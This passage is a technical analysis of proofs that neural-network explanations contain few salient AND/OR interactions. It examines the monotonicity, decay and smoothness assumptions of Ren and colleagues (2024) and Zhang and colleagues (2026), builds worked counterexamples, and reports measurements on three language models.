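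Consecutive sets in an ordering differ by only one variable, so much of the variation between contexts cancels when their scores are subtracted. If the standard deviation is 2 for the scores but 0.5 for the changes, 100 orderings estimate a step with a standard error of 0.05, compared with 0.28 for 100 independently drawn sets of each size. Both methods need about the same number of runs, because all orderings share the fully masked and intact inputs, so each ordering of 20 variables needs only 19 new runs. The heights of the curve still have a standard error of 0.2, but errors in neighbouring heights tend to be in the same direction. The advantage shrinks if single words often change the score as much as changing the whole context would.

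The "not", "bad" and "superb" example is small enough to list all six orderings:

| Order of unmasking | First change | Second change | Third change |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, superb | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| not, superb, bad | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| bad, not, superb | −2 | 3 | 4 |
| bad, superb, not | −2 | 4 | 3 |
| superb, not, bad | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| superb, bad, not | 4 | −2 | 3 |
| Average | 0.33 | 1.67 | 3 |

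The averages are the steps between the curve's successive values of 0, 0.33, 2 and 5. Averaging the same 18 changes by word instead of by position gives the Shapley values, which are 1 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 4 for "superb". Ren and colleagues estimated Shapley values by sampling in their work on baselines. An analyst who has already sampled Shapley values by random orderings can get the steps without running the network again, provided the software kept the position of each change.

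### Reading the published plot

Ren and colleagues plot curves for three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B. Each curve is for one sentence, with the order m on the horizontal axis and ū(m) on the vertical axis.

The shaded band around each curve shows the standard deviation of u(S) at each order, not a confidence interval. When the analyst has run all 1,024 masked inputs, ū(m) is the exact average for that sentence. The band shows how much the score depends on which variables are visible, so more runs would not narrow it. It has no width at m = 0 or m = n, where there is only one masked input. Overlap between the bands at neighbouring orders is not evidence against a rise in the average, and the sparsity proof does not use the bands. When the analyst instead samples t masks at each order, the error bar on each point is the standard deviation divided by √t, which is a tenth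 of the band's half-width when t = 100.

A few sample curves can't show how often sentences satisfy the monotonicity assumption, and neither can a curve averaged across sentences. If a step is +1 for one sentence and −0.4 for another, the averaged curve rises by 0.3 even though the assumption fails for the second sentence. Dividing each curve by its final value ū(n) to compare sentences can also mislead, because a negative ū(n) turns the curve upside down and makes a steady fall look like a steady rise.

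Plotting the steps, ū(m + 1) − ū(m), against m, with a line at zero, makes the monotonicity check much easier to read. On a curve that climbs by 10 log-odds units, a fall of 0.1 is one hundredth of the plot's height and may be smaller than the thickness of the line. In the step plot, it appears as a point below zero at the corresponding m. If the masks are sampled, the step plot can also show error bars for the steps themselves. Error bars on the curve's heights don't account for the positive correlation between errors in neighbouring heights computed from the same orderings, so they can make a precisely measured step look uncertain.

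## How monotonicity is used to prove that interactions are few

In 2024, Ren and colleagues tried to show that a well-behaved average-output curve limits how many interaction effects can be large. In the abstract published by ICLR, they write that they "prove the following three conditions for the emergence" of sparse interactions. This wording is misleading, because their theorems assume the three conditions, and the support for the conditions comes from experiments.

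### The three assumptions

The premises apply to one network and one input at a time:

- **Order limit:** I(S) = 0 for every group of more than M variables, where M is less than n.
- **Monotonicity:** the average-output curve never falls.
- **Decay limit:** ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m, for some constant p > 0.

Ren and colleagues defend the order limit with the example of an interaction among 100 variables. Masking any one variable would remove the interaction's effect, and they argue that a network would learn such a complex pattern only by overfitting. They also give a stronger version of the limit, in which all derivatives of the output above order M are zero, but the proof doesn't use it.

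The evidence for the order limit is a plot of interaction strength by order for three language models, in which the high-order effects are close to zero. The plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because the extraction procedure could shrink high-order effects far more than low-order ones. It adjusted each output by up to 4% of the gap between the intact and fully masked scores, so as to make the total absolute effect as small as possible. An order-10 effect adds and subtracts about a thousand outputs, so these adjustments can move it by up to about 41 times the gap. An order-2 effect combines only a few outputs, so they can hardly move it.

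### The exponent p

The decay limit restricts how far the average output can fall when the analyst masks part of the input. If p is 1.5, showing half of the variables must give at least 35% of the full rise ū(n), and showing one variable in ten must give at least 3%. If p is 0.9, these minimums are 54% and 13%.

To find the smallest p that works for a given curve, we can take each pair of neighbouring points and compute log(ū(m + 1)/ū(m)) / log((m + 1)/m). This is the slope between the two points when both axes are logarithmic. Pairs that are further apart add nothing, because the slope between them is an average of the slopes in between. For the earlier five-variable function x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₂ + x₃, the results are:

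| Step | Average output | Ratio | Smallest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.4 to 1.0 | 2.50 | 1.32 |
| 2 to 3 | 1.0 to 1.9 | 1.90 | 1.58 |
| 3 to 4 | 1.9 to 3.2 | 1.68 | 1.81 |
| 4 to 5 | 3.2 to 5.0 | 1.56 | 2.00 |

The last step determines the exponent, so p = 2. If every effect involved a single variable and the total were positive, the curve would be a straight line and p would be 1. Interactions that need several variables raise p because they contribute little until most of the input is visible. In the "green hand" example, the average output rises from 0.35 with one word visible to 5.2 with both, so p must be about 3.9.

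Ren and colleagues found that p was around 0.9 to 1.5 across sentences on the three language models. A sentence has no exponent p if ū(1) is zero or negative and a later point is positive, so any average of p leaves such sentences out.

The decay limit sets no maximum for p, so it is a weak condition for a single input. If the curve is positive from m = 1 onwards, some p always satisfies it. The assumption is restrictive only when p is small, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a small p in theory. They found much larger exponents, about 10 to 20, in a network they trained on a parity task.

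### From the curve to the order totals

The proof begins with the earlier formula for ū(m) as a weighted sum of the order totals A(k). The order limit removes every total above A(M). The other two assumptions then confine each point of the curve to a range. Monotonicity gives ū(m) ≥ ū(0) = 0. The decay limit, with m′ set to 1, gives ū(m) ≤ m^p · ū(1). Together,

0 ≤ ū(m) ≤ m^p · ū(1)

For example, with ten variables and p = 1.5, the curve cannot rise above about 32 times ū(1). The rest of the proof turns limits on the curve into limits on the order totals.

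Ren and colleagues do this by dividing each A(k) by ū(1) and writing the result in base n. With ten variables this is ordinary decimal notation. They keep the low digits separate and merge all the digits that stand for n^⌊p⌋ or more, where ⌊p⌋ is p rounded down to a whole number. Their Theorem 2 states the result:

A(k) = ( λ(k) · n^(p+δ) + a(k, ⌊p⌋ − 1) · n^(⌊p⌋−1) + … + a(k, 0) ) · ū(1)

The a's are the low digits, and a(k, 0) includes any fractional part. δ is the same for all orders and is chosen so that n^(p+δ) equals the largest absolute value among the merged parts. Every λ(k) therefore lies between −1 and 1, and at least one is exactly 1 or −1.

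So far this is only notation, since any list of numbers can be written in this way. The substance of the theorem is a limit on δ. To obtain it, Ren and colleagues put the expressions for A(k) back into the formula for one point of the curve, ū(m₀). The merged parts combine into λ · n^(p+δ), where λ is the weighted sum of the λ(k), and the low digits combine into a remainder a. The range for ū(m₀) then gives

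n^(p+δ) ≤ (n^p − a)/λ if λ is positive, and n^(p+δ) ≤ a/(−λ) if λ is negative

The proof divides by λ, so it needs a point m₀ at which λ is not zero. Ren and colleagues use a rank argument to show that such a point exists. They arrange the weights C(m, k)/C(n, k) in a matrix, with one row for each m from n down to n − M, subtract neighbouring rows, and show that a determinant is not zero. A shorter proof uses the fact that the weighted sum of the λ(k) is a polynomial in m of degree at most M that is zero at m = 0. If it were also zero at all M + 1 values from n − M to n, it would have M + 2 roots, which is possible only if all its coefficients are zero. But at least one λ(k) is 1 or −1, so the sum is nonzero for at least one of these values, which can serve as m₀.

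For the five-variable function, ū(1) is 0.4, and dividing the order totals 2, 2 and 1 by it gives 5, 5 and 2.5. The proof compares each point only with ū(1), so the exponent p can be smaller than 2. It must satisfy 5^p ≥ ū(5)/ū(1) = 12.5, and p = 1.57 is enough. This p rounds down to 1, so every multiple of 5 goes into the merged part. The two totals of 5 give n^(p+δ) = 5 with λ(1) = λ(2) = 1, and the 2.5 is a remainder. At m₀ = 5 all the weights are 1, so λ = 2 and a = 2.5. The limit is (12.5 − 2.5)/2 = 5, which the function reaches exactly.

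### From the order totals to a count

The sum of the interaction effects of a given order can be small because the effects are small or because large effects cancel. The proof therefore uses the cancellation ratio η(k) for each order k to get from these sums to the number of interactions.

Let R(k) be the number of order-k interactions with an absolute effect of at least τ. Together these contribute at least τ · R(k) to the sum of absolute effects, and by the definition of η(k) that sum is |A(k)|/|η(k)|. Dividing by τ and inserting the expression for A(k) gives Theorem 3:

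R(k) ≤ ū(1)/(τ · |η(k)|) · | λ(k) · n^(p+δ) + … + a(k, 0) |

Ren and colleagues summarise this as an upper bound that grows like n^(p+δ)/(τ|η(k)|), and argue that it is usually far below C(n, k), the number of possible groups of order k.

With only ten variables, the factor in front can easily undo this advantage. Suppose ū(1) is 0.3, τ is 0.05 and |η(k)| is 0.4, which makes the factor 15. If p + δ is 1.5 and λ(k) is 1, the leading term allows about 474 salient interactions of order 5, but there are only 252 groups of that order. With 20 variables and the same factor, it allows about 1,340 of the 15,504 possible interactions of order 5, so the bound becomes useful for larger inputs if δ stays small.

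The bound also requires |η(k)| to be much larger than 1/n. Ren and colleagues treat near-complete cancellation as a separate case, in which the bound is much higher. If the effects of an order cancel exactly, as in the earlier construction with 1,010 added interactions, η(k) is 0 and the theorem gives no limit. Later measurements suggest that complete cancellation is rare. Zhang and colleagues found a ratio above 0.1 for 96.6% of inputs to language models and 86.9% of inputs to image networks. But their ratio pools all orders, so it could be 0.3 even if the effects of one order cancel almost completely.

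The count also depends on the threshold τ. In an appendix, Ren and colleagues argue that the choice of τ matters little, because a network either has an interaction among exactly a given set of variables, with a considerable effect, or has none, with an effect of zero. They write that the many terms in an effect would add up to something tiny but not zero only by coincidence. But they also report that the strengths in their plots decrease roughly exponentially below the threshold, as one would expect from a continuous range of effects with no gap between the large ones and zero.

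### What the proof takes from monotonicity

The proof uses monotonicity once, to show that ū(m) is never negative, which is a much weaker condition. For example, the curve 0, 1, 3, 2, 4 is not monotone, but it never goes below zero, so the proof applies to it unchanged.

In most cases the proof does not need monotonicity even for this. Setting m to n in the decay limit gives

ū(m′) ≥ (m′/n)^p · ū(n)

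If the intact input scores at least as high as the fully masked one, the right-hand side is nonnegative, and so is every point of the curve. Ren and colleagues' filter kept only sentences with a positive ū(n). For those sentences, the decay limit already implies everything the proof derives from monotonicity.

Between 10% and 15% of the tested sentences were not monotone, and Ren and colleagues write that they cannot prove sparsity for them. However, their theorems cover every one of these sentences whose curve stays above zero from m = 1 onwards. A small dip in the curve therefore does not matter for the proof, but a negative average does, particularly at m = 1, because the proof divides by ū(1).

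The proof also works without the order limit. If M equals n, interactions of every order are allowed, and the polynomial in the rank argument has degree at most n. It would need to be zero at all n + 1 values from 0 to n, which is still one more root than a nonzero polynomial of that degree can have. The theorems therefore hold for any input whose curve is positive from m = 1 onwards, with whatever p that curve requires. Very many functions meet this condition, including some with hundreds of large interactions.

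### Monotone curves with many interactions

Take a majority vote among five variables, where the output is 1 if at least three are visible and 0 otherwise. The curve is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, which never falls. The interaction effects are:

| Order | Number of groups | Effect of each group | Order total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | −3 | −15 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

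The majority vote has 16 non-zero interactions out of 31, and its largest effect is six times its largest output, so monotonicity alone does not guarantee sparsity. The three assumptions together may still do so, because the majority vote breaks two of them. It has an interaction of order 5, so no M below 5 works, and ū(1) is 0 while ū(3) is 1, so no p works either. However, the decay limit also excludes some sparse functions, such as an idiom whose two words have no effect separately, which has only one interaction.

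An OR function is a more serious problem. Suppose an image has ten patches and the output is 1 if at least one of the first nine is visible, while the tenth patch has no effect. The average output is 0.9 with one patch visible and 1 with two or more. This function meets all three assumptions:

- It has no interaction of order 10, so the order limit holds with M = 9, the value that Ren and colleagues use in their own experiment.
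- The curve never falls.
- The decay limit holds for any p of at least 0.16, which includes the whole range measured on language models.

Written as AND interactions, the function has an effect of +1 for every odd-sized group of the nine patches and −1 for every even-sized group, so 511 of the 1,023 effects are non-zero, all equally strong. All the effects of a given order have the same sign and |η(k)| is 1 throughout, so cancellation is not the explanation. The example also doesn't depend on the flat part of the curve, because adding 0.01 to the output for each visible patch makes the curve rise at every step and changes only the single-variable effects.

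Theorem 2 still holds here because δ grows to fit the total. The total for order 5 is 126, which is 140 times ū(1). With p = 1, n^p is only 10, so δ has to be about 1.15 to raise n^(p+δ) to 140. On the paper's project page, Ren and colleagues write that if |η(k)| is not extremely small, the number of salient interactions is much less than the total number of possible ones. The example contradicts this informal conclusion, because half of the possible interactions are salient.

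Ren and colleagues discuss the OR function using the example of a network that detects sky if at least one of several patches is blue. They say that such a network breaks the order limit, which is true when the OR covers all n variables but not when it leaves one out. They also suggest treating the OR as a single concept and removing it before computing the interactions. The combined AND-OR model does this and would describe the ten-patch function with one OR interaction, but the 2024 theorems cover only AND interactions. A monotone curve for the whole output also does not constrain the AND and OR parts separately, so the theorems do not apply to the combined model without further assumptions.

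A low order limit M guarantees sparsity regardless of the curve, because few groups are small enough to have an effect. With ten variables, M = 3 allows only 175 groups to have an effect, while M = 9 rules out only the group that contains all ten.

Later papers usually leave out the qualifications. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* presents the three conditions as enough for a small number of AND-OR interactions, and the passage where Lou and colleagues list them includes no condition on cancellation. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* describes them as proved "sufficient conditions for the sparsity of AND interactions". The ten-patch function shows that the three conditions alone do not guarantee sparsity.

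### Few interactions without a monotone curve

Monotonicity is not necessary for sparsity either. Consider ten variables and the function

v = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃

It has four interactions. One might get something like it from three pieces of evidence that each support an answer but look suspicious when they all appear together. The average output is 0.3m − C(m, 3)/60, which gives these values from m = 0 to m = 10:

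0, 0.30, 0.60, 0.88, 1.13, 1.33, 1.47, 1.52, 1.47, 1.30, 1.00

The curve peaks at m = 7 and then falls for three steps, because the negative triple is rarely complete until most of the variables are visible. The function fails the monotonicity check even though 1,019 of its 1,023 effects are zero. But it stays above zero and satisfies the decay limit with p = 1, so the theorems still apply.

More generally, sparsity does not depend on the sign of the output. In a two-class problem, switching the target from "positive" to "negative" turns the curve upside down but does not change the absolute value of any interaction effect. The two explanations therefore have the same number of salient interactions, but at most one can satisfy the monotonicity assumption unless the curve is completely flat.

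### How much the bound adds

Knowing n and p is not enough to estimate how many interactions to expect from the growth rate n^(p+δ), because δ is not known in advance. It is defined by the largest merged part among the order totals, which are sums of the interaction effects that the theorem is supposed to limit. The inequality for δ does not help, since λ and a also come from the order totals. Multiplying it out just gives back ū(m₀) ≤ n^p · ū(1) or ū(m₀) ≥ 0, the statements it was derived from.

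Inserting the definition of η(k) simplifies matters further. The right-hand side of Theorem 3 is |A(k)|/(τ|η(k)|), and |η(k)| is |A(k)| divided by the sum of absolute effects. As long as A(k) is not zero, it cancels out:

R(k) ≤ (1/τ) · Σ |I(S)|, summed over all groups of k variables

This means that if the absolute effects of some order add up to 10, at most 100 of them can be 0.1 or larger. The bound holds for every function, monotone or not, and for random numbers too. It no longer involves the curve, the exponent p or any of the three assumptions. They could add something only if there were a reason to believe, without first computing the interactions, that η(k) is above some value.

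Getting an actual number from the theory requires computing the interactions, because η(k) depends on the effect of every group of order k, although Ren and colleagues write that the theory guarantees sparsity in most classification tasks without this step. The rest can be calculated from the curve. An analyst who has computed the curve exactly can recover every A(k) with the inverse formula, without p or δ. If the analyst also assumes a minimum for |η(k)|, based on similar inputs, using that minimum in |A(k)|/(τ|η(k)|) gives an upper limit on the count. The 2026 bound of Zhang and colleagues also has a measured cancellation ratio in its denominator. A sampled curve is not accurate enough for this calculation. With ten variables, the formula for A(5) multiplies ū(2) and ū(3) by 2,520, so an error of 0.01 in either changes the total by about 25.

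### The reported bounds

Ren and colleagues compared the bound with the actual number of salient interactions for the three language models, with M = 9. They also included a five-layer network trained on a table of features of TV news broadcasts. The threshold τ was 5% of the largest absolute effect for the language models and 10% for the tabular network.

| Network | Salient interactions (mean) | Bound (mean) | Standard deviation of the bound | Mean bound as a share of 1,024 |
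|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 28.7 | 197.8 | 188.9 | 19% |
| LLaMA-7B | 50.5 | 293.2 | 287.3 | 29% |
| Aquila-7B | 30.1 | 184.2 | 124.7 | 18% |
| Tabular network | 54.4 | 229.1 | 139.5 | 22% |

The counts are low, and they are the better evidence for sparsity. The bounds are four to seven times as high. For OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, the standard deviation of the bound is nearly as large as its mean, so for some sentences the bound must be far above the average. (In the text, Ren and colleagues give the range of the bounds as about 200 to 260, but the means in their table run from 184 to 293.)

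They report no values of δ or η(k) alongside these bounds. If they inserted each sentence's own values into Theorem 3, the bound is the sum of the absolute effects divided by τ. A mean of 198 for OPT-1.3B would then mean that the effects in a typical sentence add up to about ten times the largest one. That is a reasonable measure of how concentrated the effects are, but it measures sparsity a second time rather than predicting it from the shape of the curve. The 4% adjustment of the outputs also affects the bound directly, because the extraction procedure minimises the sum of absolute effects, which is the bound's numerator.

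The counts also allow a rough check of the order limit. For OPT-1.3B sentences with a monotone curve, Ren and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper an average of 29.06 salient interactions across all orders and 28.73 up to order 9. If both figures cover the same sentences and use the same threshold, the difference of 0.33 means that the one interaction of order 10 was salient in about a third of the sentences. The same subtraction gives 18% for LLaMA-7B and 3% for Aquila-7B. The order limit would then have failed for a substantial share of the OPT-1.3B sentences, even with M set as high as the assumption allows.

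## The 2026 conditions: monotonicity with smoothness

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues replaced the three assumptions of the 2024 proof with two. They kept monotonicity, dropped the order limit and the decay limit, and added a limit on how sharply the average-output curve may bend. They also extended the argument to explanations that combine AND and OR interactions. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, from May 2026, relies on all three of the older assumptions.

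### The two criteria

For a given network and input, Zhang and colleagues require:

- **Monotonicity:** ū(m) < ū(m′) whenever m < m′.
- **Smoothness:** |ū(m + 2) − 2ū(m + 1) + ū(m)| ≤ C/n for every m from 0 to n − 2, where C is a constant.

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) had already used the strict inequality when restating the 2024 condition.

The expression in the smoothness criterion is the second difference of the curve, the amount by which one step differs from the step before it. Zhang and colleagues first scale the output so that it is 0 for the fully masked input and just under 1 for the intact input. The average step is then about 1/n, so C is the largest permitted change between neighbouring steps, as a multiple of the average step. With C = 1, the step after an average one can be as small as zero or as large as twice the average.

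A curve in log odds has to be rescaled before checking it against a value of C. Dividing by ū(n) is the natural choice. A much larger divisor would shrink every second difference, so almost any curve would pass the check.

The smallest C that works is easy to calculate for the functions in earlier sections. The last column gives the smallest exponent p under the old decay limit.

| Function | Smallest C | Smallest p |
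|---|---|---|
| Ten variables with equal effects | 0 | 1 |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₂ + x₃, with five variables | 0.5 | 2 |
| One two-word idiom among ten variables | 0.22 | none |
| Majority vote of five | 5 | none |
| OR over nine of ten patches | 8 | 0.16 |

Smoothness sorts these examples better than the decay limit did. The idiom, which has a single interaction, easily satisfies it, while the nine-patch OR, which has 511 AND interactions, fails unless C is at least 8. But the new model includes OR interactions and can describe the nine-patch OR with only one, so smoothness excludes a function that is simple in that model.

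### Smoothness as a limit on average synergy

As mentioned earlier, the second difference is an average interaction between pairs of variables. To see why, choose a random set S of m variables and two further variables i and j at random, and compute

u(S ∪ {i, j}) − u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S ∪ {j}) + u(S)

This is the synergy of i and j in the context S, which is what the two add together minus what each adds separately. S ∪ {i, j} is a random set of size m + 2, S ∪ {i} and S ∪ {j} are random sets of size m + 1, and S is a random set of size m. Averaging over all choices therefore gives ū(m + 2) − 2ū(m + 1) + ū(m).

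For "green hand", the only context is the empty one. The second difference is 5.2 − 2 × 0.35 = 4.5, which is the interaction effect of the pair. Dividing this by the final value of 5.2 gives 0.87, so C must be at least 1.73.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, introduced the "multi-order interaction" I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j), the average synergy of a fixed pair of variables i and j over all contexts of size m. They also stated that when the context grows from m to m + 1 variables, the average marginal contribution of variable i changes by the mean of I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) over all other variables j. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) includes a proof. Averaging this change over i as well gives the second difference again.

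The two criteria are linked because the step from m to m + 1 equals ū(1), the average contribution of a variable on its own, plus the sum of the second differences at all smaller context sizes. Monotonicity therefore requires that accumulated negative synergy never exceed ū(1), while smoothness limits how much synergy can accumulate at each stage.

The smoothness criterion depends only on the average synergy, so strong pair effects of opposite sign can cancel. In the earlier example with four variables and pair effects of +c and −c, the curve is straight and meets it with C = 0, however large c is.

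The earlier finding that these interactions are weakest in middle-sized contexts suggests where a curve is most likely to bend. In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021) divided images into 16 × 16 patches and usually found strong interactions when the context held fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the patches. Their 2025 extension added four transformer architectures for language, on three datasets. They attribute the pattern to training. The number of contexts of size m is C(n − 2, m), which is largest at middle sizes, so they argue that the training signal for those contexts varies the most and is the hardest to learn from.

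The magnitude of an average can't exceed the average of the absolute values, so weak interactions at middle sizes mean the curve bends little in the middle. Strong interactions at the two ends could bend the curve sharply there, although they may cancel. The published strengths are relative to the mean over all sizes, so they don't determine C.

### How AND and OR totals enter the curve

With both kinds of interaction, each order has two totals, A_and(k) and A_or(k). To get the curve, we average the earlier rule for adding up AND and OR effects, which *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) derives, over the masked inputs with m visible variables:

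ū(m) = Σ [C(m, k)/C(n, k)] · A_and(k) + Σ [1 − C(n − m, k)/C(n, k)] · A_or(k)

with both sums over k from 1 to n. The AND coefficient is the same as before. The OR coefficient is the chance that m random variables include at least one member of a given group of k. They miss it only if all k members are among the n − m masked variables, which has probability C(n − m, k)/C(n, k).

A function of five variables will be useful for the rest of this section:

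v = (x₁ and x₂) + (x₃ or x₄) − x₅

| Visible variables m | x₁ and x₂ | x₃ or x₄ | −x₅ | ū(m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

The curve is a straight line, although the function contains a synergy, a redundancy and a harmful variable. The AND pair bends the curve upwards and the OR pair bends it downwards by the same amount, so the bends cancel.

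The curve no longer determines the order totals, although it did when there were only AND interactions. Five variables that each add 0.2 produce the same straight line, but their single-variable total is 1 instead of −1, and they have no pairwise interactions.

### The minimisation and the bound

Zhang and colleagues deal with this by looking for the smallest totals that could have produced the curve. They define

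M = minimum of Σ ( |A_and(k)| + |A_or(k)| )

over all order totals whose curve stays within ε of ū(m) at every m. (This M is a sum of effects and has nothing to do with the order limit M of the 2024 proof.) The same ε serves as the threshold for a salient interaction. For ten variables, this is a small linear programme with about 20 unknowns, which a standard solver handles at once.

The bound on the number of salient interactions is

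U = M/(ηε)

Here η is the cancellation ratio computed over all orders and both kinds of interaction together. If the absolute effects add up to L, at most L/ε interactions can be salient, as in the last step of the 2024 proof. By the definition of η, L equals the sum of the absolute order totals divided by η. Replacing that sum with M gives U.

For the straight line ū(m) = m/n, M is 1 − ε. A single-variable total of 1 − ε is enough, because its curve is never more than ε below the line. No smaller sum works, because all the coefficients are 1 at m = n, so the totals must add up to at least 1 − ε.

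With ε = 0.02, the bound U is 0.98/(0.02η), or 49/η. If ten variables each contribute 0.1, η is 1 and the bound is 49, although there are only ten interactions. If η is 0.376, the average for language models, the bound is about 130.

The argument about m = n applies to every curve that ends at 1, so none can have a smaller M than the straight line, and some require a larger one. A positive AND total adds an upward bend that stays the same or grows from left to right, and a positive OR total adds a downward bend that stays the same or fades. Positive totals can therefore describe a curve that flattens first and steepens later, but not an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again. An S-shaped curve requires negative totals, which push M above ū(n).

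The minimisation works for any curve, including a decreasing one, so the formula requires neither criterion. The criteria limit which curves it is applied to.

### A minimum is not an upper bound

M is the smallest sum of order totals compatible with the curve, so the real sum may be larger. For the five-variable function, the real totals are −1, 1 and 1, whose absolute values sum to 3, but M is 1 − ε. Zhang and colleagues derive the bound in their Supplementary Note 1. Under the definitions in their Methods section, replacing the real sum with M makes U too small.

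The error can be large enough to make the bound fail. Suppose 100 variables are in 20 groups of five, and each group has a copy of the five-variable function with its effects divided by 20. The curve is again a straight line from 0 to 1, so both criteria hold, with C = 0. There are 60 interactions with effects of 0.05 or −0.05, all salient at ε = 0.02. Effects of the same order and kind all have the same sign, so η is 1. The bound is then 49, which is less than the actual count of 60.

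No explanation that matches this function can have a smaller sum of absolute effects. The output is 2 if only the first four variables of every group are visible, and −1 if only the fifth variable of every group is visible. An interaction can change the output by at most its absolute effect, so any explanation that matches both outputs needs absolute effects that add up to at least 3. The 60 absolute effects here add up to exactly 3. Zhang and colleagues' extraction procedure, which minimises this sum, could therefore return these effects, slightly shrunk because it tolerates errors of up to ε.

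Putting M in the numerator of η as well repairs the bound. M then cancels, U becomes the sum of the absolute effects divided by ε, and the bound for the example is 150, which is valid. But the 2024 theorem reduces to the same inequality, which holds for any function, whatever the shape of its curve.

### The simulation

Zhang and colleagues estimated how C limits M by simulation rather than deriving a formula. For each combination of n, C and ε, they drew 10,000 random curves that satisfy both criteria, computed M for each, and took the 95th percentile. They chose values of C similar to those they had observed in real networks, and kept ε small relative to the output. The 95th percentile was at most 7.8 in one group of settings and at most 108.5 in another.

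They compare these figures with the 2ⁿ⁺¹ candidate interactions and conclude that the interactions are remarkably sparse. The comparison is misleading because M is a sum of effects, which has to be divided by ηε to give a count. With M = 7.8, ε = 0.02 and the average η for language models, U is about 1,040. An input with ten variables has 2,048 candidates, so this bound would rule out only about half of them. With M = 108.5, U is about 14,400.

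A percentile also leaves out the worst 5% of the curves, and "95%" refers to curves drawn uniformly at random, which may look quite different from those of trained networks. The smoothness condition still allows jagged curves. With C = 1, the steps may alternate between half and one and a half times the average height along the whole curve. According to the abstract, the two criteria provably lead to sparse interactions, but such a simulation can at most show that M is usually moderate.

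Anyone with a measured curve can skip the simulation and solve the minimisation for that curve without choosing C. The result describes the actual input.

### The measured cancellation ratio

The bound also depends on η, which Zhang and colleagues say they measured rather than derived. It was above 0.1 for most samples. Its mean was 0.376 in language models and 0.247 in image networks, so on average more than three quarters of the interaction strength in an image cancels out within the order totals.

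At η = 0.1, the bound is 490 even for a straight line. About one image in eight has an η of 0.1 or lower, and no theory sets a lower limit on η. Using the mean of η also understates the typical bound, because U depends on 1/η, and a few samples with very low η greatly raise the average of 1/η.

The ratio η depends on the network and on which explanation the extraction procedure returns. The procedure minimises the sum of absolute effects, which is the denominator of η, and several explanations can have the same minimum. In the example with 100 variables, we can pair up the 20 harmful variables and replace each pair of single effects with one AND and one OR without changing the function, since a + b = (a and b) + (a or b). There are still 60 interactions and their absolute effects still add up to 3, but the negative pair effects now offset the positive ones, so η drops from 1 to 1/3 and U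 rises from 49 to 147.

### Monotonicity for the OR part

Papers that use OR interactions often treat them as a form of AND interaction. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) does this by swapping the two states, so that the baseline values become the input and the original values become the masked state. A group's OR effect is then, up to sign, an AND effect of the swapped input. If this always worked, a proof for AND interactions would also cover OR interactions.

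To see what happens to monotonicity, let g(T) be the amount of output lost when the variables in T are masked, counting only the OR part of the output. The AND effects of g are exactly the OR effects of that part. Its average curve is

ḡ(m) = ū_or(n) − ū_or(n − m)

The steps of ḡ are those of ū_or in reverse order, so ḡ rises throughout if ū_or does. The second differences are also reversed in order and have the opposite sign, so smoothness still holds after the exchange with the same C. This is an advantage over the decay limit, which may not hold after the exchange. For example, the OR over nine of ten patches satisfies the decay limit with p = 0.16, but its reversed curve stays at 0 until nine variables have been masked, so no p satisfies the limit.

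Monotonicity of the OR part is the condition that matters, and a monotone total doesn't guarantee it. In the five-variable function, the total is a straight line, but "x₃ or x₄" adds nothing at the last step. Any share of −x₅ in the OR part therefore makes that part decrease at that step, and any share in the AND part makes that part decrease at the first step, where "x₁ and x₂" adds nothing. At least one part is not monotone, however we divide −x₅ between them.

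*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* avoids the problem by assuming, for simplicity, that each part is half of the output, so both parts rise whenever the total does. The usual extraction, described by Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, starts from equal halves but then adjusts the split separately for every masked input to make the interactions as sparse as possible. This adjustment doesn't guarantee that either part stays monotone.

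Cheng and colleagues write in one place that the 2024 paper proved most AND-OR interactions negligible, but in another that nobody had proved sparsity for AND and OR interactions together. The second statement is correct. Because no such proof existed, they counted salient interactions directly and found averages of about 22 per image for handwritten digits and 46 for small photographs.

The 2026 criteria apply to the curve of the whole output and don't require the AND part or the OR part to be monotone. An analyst who wants to extend an AND result to OR interactions needs the OR part to be monotone, and can check this by averaging the extracted OR part at each m and plotting the averages against m.

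## Tests in trained language models

Both proofs assume monotonicity, so measuring curves is the only way to check whether trained language models satisfy it. Ren and colleagues counted monotone sentences for three models in 2024, and Zhang and colleagues tested ten newer models in 2026.

### The 2024 test

The three models were OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B from Meta and Aquila-7B from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, all released in 2022 or 2023. The texts were the first 1,000 of more than 20,000 SQuAD passages, each cut off before the target word. Every input had at least 30 words, of which ten were variables, so even the fully masked input contained about 20 words or more. The curves were computed from all 1,024 masked versions of each input, so they have no sampling error.

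| Model | Minimum rise | Monotone sentences | Salient interactions if monotone | Salient interactions if not monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 89.87% | 29.06 (52.46) | 42.67 (38.87) |
| LLaMA-7B | 2 | 84.52% | 50.71 (40.35) | 79.71 (59.43) |
| Aquila-7B | 3 | 87.46% | 30.16 (26.22) | 65.94 (69.99) |

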